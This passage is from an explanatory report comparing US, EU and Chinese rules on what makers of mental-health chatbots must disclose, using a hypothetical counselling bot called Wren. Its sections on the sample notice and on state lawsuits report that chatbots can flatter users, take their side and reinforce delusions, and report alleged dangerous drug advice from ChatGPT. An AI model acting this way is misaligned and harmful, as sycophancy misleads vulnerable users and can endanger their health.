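| Training and supervision | "Two therapists rated sample replies last year. Nobody supervises your conversations." |
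| Purpose and limits | "Wren is for talking through everyday stress. We have not tested whether it helps with depression." |
| Risks | "Wren may take your side when you are wrong. Talk to someone who knows you before a big decision." |
| Confidentiality | "Our staff can read your messages. A court could order us to hand them over, and we may sell them if the company fails." |
| Crisis | "If you mention suicide, Wren will give you a crisis number. It will not alert anyone." |
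| Money | "The maker of Stillwater Plus pays us to recommend it." |
| If the service ends | "We may change or close Wren. We will give you 30 days' notice." |

Clients should see the entries on confidentiality, crisis and supervision before they send a first message. A client can't take back what she has typed, she may need help that same night, and if she thinks a therapist is monitoring the conversation, she may not call anyone else. The other entries could wait until she has looked around.

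The last entry may matter more to users later than it does when they sign up. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* found that some Character.AI users grieved when a chatbot was deleted or they lost access to it. A retiring counselor would normally help clients find somebody else, and Wren's maker could use the 30 days to do the same for its users.

The entry on training doesn't mention the people who rated the underlying model's replies for its developer. Wren's maker doesn't know who they were, so it could add, "Another company trained the model behind Wren, and we don't know who judged its replies about suicide."

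## What does the law require to be disclosed, and to whom?

In most places with chatbot laws, Wren's maker would have to include only one part of that notice, the statement that Wren is software. Very few of these laws would require the company to describe Wren's training, and none would require it to publish an error rate. When a law does require information about training, the company usually has to give it to a regulator or a hospital, or keep it in its own files.

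### A review of 793 state bills

The broadest count comes from *Governing AI in Mental Health*, by Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues. They searched all 50 US states for bills on AI and health introduced between January 2022 and May 19, 2025. They found 793 and judged that 143 of these could affect AI used for mental health. Eleven states had enacted 20 of the 143.

| Provision | Bills, out of 143 |
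|---|---|
| Any disclosure or consent requirement | 96 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 33 |
| A public register of AI systems | 19 |
| Explicit informed consent to AI in mental health care | 4 |

Shumate and colleagues conclude that clinicians and patients depend on products whose makers do not have to provide data on training, safety or results. They also find no bill that explicitly considered people with limited English, so none would have offered anything specific to a woman who asks about her medicines in Spanish.

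Most of the bills had not become law, so the count shows what legislators were considering more than what companies must do. It is also out of date, because it includes no relevant bills from Oregon, Tennessee or Idaho, which have all since passed chatbot laws.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

California's SB 243, enacted as *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. The company offering a chatbot must tell adults they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must always tell users it knows are minors, and remind them at least every three hours.

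Utah's HB 452 is narrower, covering only chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Other states require the notice at different times. The dates below come from the statutes and two law firms' summaries, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

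| Law | In force from | When users must learn that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | May 7, 2025 | Before first use, after more than seven days away, and whenever they ask |
| New York's AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Adults: if they could be misled. Known minors: always, with reminders every three hours |
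| Connecticut SB 5 | October 1, 2026 | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | The summaries give no schedule for adults |
| Nebraska LB 525 | July 1, 2027 | The summaries give no schedule for adults |

Under these schedules, the people who use a chatbot most regularly would see Utah's notice least often. A woman who talks to Wren for 40 minutes every night would see it once, before her first conversation, and then only if she asked or stayed away for more than a week. In New York, she would see a notice every evening if Wren counts as a companion.

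Reminders every three hours would not reach her in any state. Nor would they reach most teenagers, who spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to OpenAI figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Legislators presumably had much heavier users in mind. Those users may need help most, but Ibrahim and colleagues' test of a plain banner gives little reason to think that reminders help them.

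California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies when a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In a continuing online chat, the notice must stay on the screen. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are also exempt from the notice requirement. This gives clinics a good reason to have a provider check the AI's work, which may protect patients more than a notice would. But a doctor who skims a draft for five seconds might claim the same exemption as one who rewrites it, and the patient doesn't have to be told in either case that AI was involved.

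### Limits on what an AI may claim to be

Several states restrict what companies can claim about a chatbot rather than requiring more disclosure. California's AB 489 bars developers and deployers from using terms that imply a licensed person is providing the advice. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, each use is a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce the law. Wren's maker could face enforcement over the opening line of its system prompt, "You are Wren, a warm counselor with years of experience".

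Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026, prohibits companies from advertising that an AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Nebraska's law will add a similar restriction to its AI notice. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), a chatbot may not present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, written while the law was still a bill, describes how therapists could also use AI to draft treatment plans if they reviewed and approved them. Before recording a session for an AI tool, a therapist must get the client's consent to the tool and its purpose. The therapist does not have to tell the client how the tool was trained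 or how often its notes contain mistakes. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

These laws can stop dangerous false claims. But Shumate and colleagues warn that a developer may avoid a state's rules by marketing its chatbot as a wellness tool or companion, much as it can avoid having the chatbot labeled a medical device.

### Publishing safety procedures

California's SB 243 requires a notice and also bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it on its website. From July 2027, the company must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online.

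Each company's reports will cover its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made. If two companies each report 1,000 referrals, one may have identified nearly every user at risk while the other missed thousands. The reports would not show this difference, because companies do not have to estimate how many people they missed. The law also limits the reports to the listed items, so the Office of Suicide Prevention cannot use them to find out.

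An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to disclose more. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they would have reported how often users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, with a summary of the results on the company's website. The final law includes none of these requirements, although the number of times a chatbot raised suicide may have been the most useful figure for parents.

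New York and Washington also require companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Oregon requires crisis referrals and annual filings. People can sue in California, Oregon and Washington, and in California and Oregon they can claim $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

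### Utah's defence for companies that keep records

Utah's HB 452 is the only one of these state chatbot laws that asks a company to write down how its chatbot was trained, and even there it is optional. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a supplier accused of practising without a licence, or of unprofessional conduct, can defend itself by showing that it did four things:

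1. It wrote a policy on the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits, and on how it tests the chatbot, involves licensed therapists and responds to danger.
2. It kept records that describe the underlying models, the training data, its privacy practices and its efforts to make the chatbot accurate and safe.
3. It filed the policy with the state's Division of Professional Licensing.
4. It was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

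The supplier files the policy but can keep the training records to itself. A regulator or court would probably see them only if the supplier raised the defence, and users would have no right to see them. The defence does not cover fines for violating the supplier's other duties, such as disclosing that the chatbot is an AI. WSGR Data Advisor's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025) notes that the state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each of these violations.

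Wren's maker would struggle with the second step because it doesn't know what data the underlying model was trained on. The law doesn't specify how detailed the records must be. The company might copy the developer's public summary, which could meet the requirement while containing almost nothing about health.

The policy could be more useful to clients than the records. It must explain how the supplier makes sure that users understand the chatbot's purpose, capabilities and limits. It must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. A supplier that took this demanding standard seriously would have to collect the kind of results that clients now lack, but it would not have to publish them.

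Two other parts of HB 452 apply whether or not a supplier wants the defence. Wren could not recommend Stillwater Plus to a client in Utah without identifying the recommendation as an advertisement and disclosing the payment. Wren's maker also could not sell what the client had typed, which appears to rule out the kind of sale that Character.AI's users faced. These rules probably protect the client more than another reminder that Wren is software would.

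The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to mental health chatbots* (2026), a bill introduced in February, copies most of Utah's approach, including its provision on training records, and adds a notice every 30 minutes.

### Europe and China

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. As in California, a company could argue that its users already know.

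Article 13 requires much more disclosure, but to professionals. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The maker must give instructions to the organisation using the system, covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also explain how the system performs for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training and test data.

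A hospital in Madrid that bought an AI tool for checking drug interactions could therefore learn how well the tool works on patients like its own. Article 13 would not give the hospital's patients a right to the same document. They will also have to wait for any indirect benefit, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, delayed the high-risk rules. The date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk uses, such as emergency triage.

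A general assistant or a wellness app is usually not high-risk, so its maker does not have to provide an Article 13 document. Article 53 still requires developers of general-purpose models to publish training summaries.

China also gives users and regulators different information. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require services to mark AI-generated text or show a notice in the chat window. Measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 allow regulators inspecting a service to require its provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, and the rules its annotators followed. Few other laws mention annotation. A Chinese regulator could therefore find out who judged an assistant's replies about suicide and by what standard, but a user could not demand this information.

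### Who receives what

The table shows who must receive each kind of information under the main laws. A dash means the law does not require disclosure to anyone.

| Law | That it is an AI | How it was trained | How well it performs | How it handles safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | User, in some cases | – | – | Public, and the state from July 2027 |
| California AB 3030 | Patient, unless a licensed provider reviewed the message | – | – | – |
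| Utah HB 452 | User | Company's own files, if it wants the defence | State, as a description of limits, if it wants the defence | State, if it wants the defence |
| New York's companion law | User | – | – | – |
| California AB 2013 | – | Public, in summary | – | – |
| EU Article 50 | User | – | – | – |
| EU Article 13 | – | Clinic or hospital, where appropriate | Clinic or hospital | Clinic or hospital |
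| EU Article 53 | – | Public, in summary; regulator and app companies in more detail | Regulator and app companies | – |
| China's rules | User | Regulator, on request | – | Regulator, for some services |

Chatbot laws generally require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, but require facts about its training to be disclosed only to others or not at all. The main exceptions are AB 2013 and Article 53, which require public summaries that a user can read if she knows they exist. US laws written specifically for chatbots usually don't require any disclosure about training. Requirements to tell people they are dealing with an AI are less common across AI legislation as a whole, appearing in only 33 of the 143 bills (23%) in the review by Shumate and colleagues.

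The pattern has practical reasons. Every deployer knows that its chatbot is an AI, can say so in one sentence, and cannot claim the fact is a trade secret. An inspector can check the notice by opening the app, but would need access to the developer's records to check a description of the training.

Sending some training facts to hospitals and regulators also makes sense, but the laws' treatment of performance is harder to defend. None of these laws requires anyone to tell a patient the error rate, even though she can act on it and a company can measure it without revealing its training data.

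### One duty or several

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, circulates model bills for states to copy. Its draft *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act* would require only one disclosure. A mental health chatbot would have to tell the user at the first interaction that it is an AI and not a human. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if ALEC's task force and board approve it.

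The draft borrows from Utah but asks for less in almost every respect:

| | Utah HB 452 | ALEC's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots it covers | Those that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as helping with mental health | Only those that the supplier "clearly and frequently markets" for that purpose |
| AI notice | Before first use, after more than seven days away, and on request | At the first interaction |
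| Records of training data | Needed for the defence | Not needed |
| What the defence covers | Claims of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct | Nearly any claim about the chatbot's design or output |
| Largest fine for a missing notice | $2,500 per violation | $2,000, and only if the violation was knowing and willful |

A supplier would have to register to get ALEC's safe harbor, and file a plain-language policy covering the chatbot's purpose, capabilities and limits, how it responds to danger, and how users can report problems. The supplier would have a complete defence unless it had acted with fraud, gross negligence or willful misconduct. Even an unregistered supplier would not be liable for ordinary negligence.

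ALEC argues that heavy regulation would discourage investment, favour large companies and leave people without help, especially in rural and low-income areas with few therapists. The shortage is real, and a small company may not be able to afford Utah's testing. But the draft doesn't fit well with its own principle that consumers should have "the information necessary to make informed choices", because the supplier would have to describe the chatbot's limits to the state but would not have to show users that description. One more sentence requiring the supplier to post the policy in the app would largely fix this at almost no cost.

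Consumer groups take the opposite position, that chatbot companies should get no special protection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, argues in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption" and that existing rules on consumer protection, privacy and security cover chatbots. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups applied the same idea to therapy, asking federal and state authorities to investigate "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms for practising without a licence.

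Under ALEC's draft, a registered supplier could defeat many claims of this kind. Under the consumer groups' approach, a company could be sued over any misleading statement but would be less certain about what it must tell users in advance. Neither approach by itself would give a client a description of the training or an error rate before she used the assistant.

### Suing over claims of safety

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. These laws predate chatbots and do not list what a company must disclose. In general, a state has to show that a company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them.

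Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves.

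Iowa's suit particularly emphasizes missing warnings. According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), the suit cites a case brought by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son he could safely take a combination of drugs that killed him. If that is what happened, a notice that ChatGPT was an AI would have made no difference. A warning that it makes mistakes about drug combinations might have helped him, and a correct answer certainly would have.

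OpenAI replied that it has built protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it works with outside experts. Levy reports that the company also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". The courts have yet to test the states' allegations.

Other states have brought similar cases. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in June, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune (2026). Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe. Texas sued on October 23, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports a November suit over allegedly deceptive safety claims. California already had SB 243, AB 489 and AB 3030, but none directly requires a company to support a general claim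 that its product is safe.

Consumer law can also apply in states that have no chatbot law. Shumate and colleagues had found no relevant bills in Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas or West Virginia, five of the eight states that sued in October.

If a state proved in one of these cases that OpenAI knew its training methods made ChatGPT too agreeable, and that this would have mattered to users, the court might decide that OpenAI should have told them. OpenAI's account of why GPT-4o became sycophantic might be useful evidence. But a court could order OpenAI to change ChatGPT without deciding what the company should have disclosed.

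The penalties could be large. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants $10,000 for each violation. If a court counted one violation per user, 50,000 users would bring the total to $500 million. This approach has already worked for the states. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with nearly every state.

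Lawsuits still have weaknesses as a way of informing people. They usually come after someone has been hurt, and may take years. They could also discourage useful disclosure, because a state can check an exact safety rate but not a company's statement that it "cares deeply about safety." The claims about omissions partly correct for this by making it risky to stay silent about a known danger. A company might respond with a long list of warnings that protects it in court but that few users will read.

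### Federal attempts to stop state laws

Congress can override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 to 1. When Congress considered a similar ban that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Connecticut, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Tennessee and Washington passed chatbot laws in the following months.

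A company that operates nationally can fairly complain about having to follow a different schedule of notices in each state. Congress could solve that problem by setting one national schedule while still letting states sue over false claims of safety.
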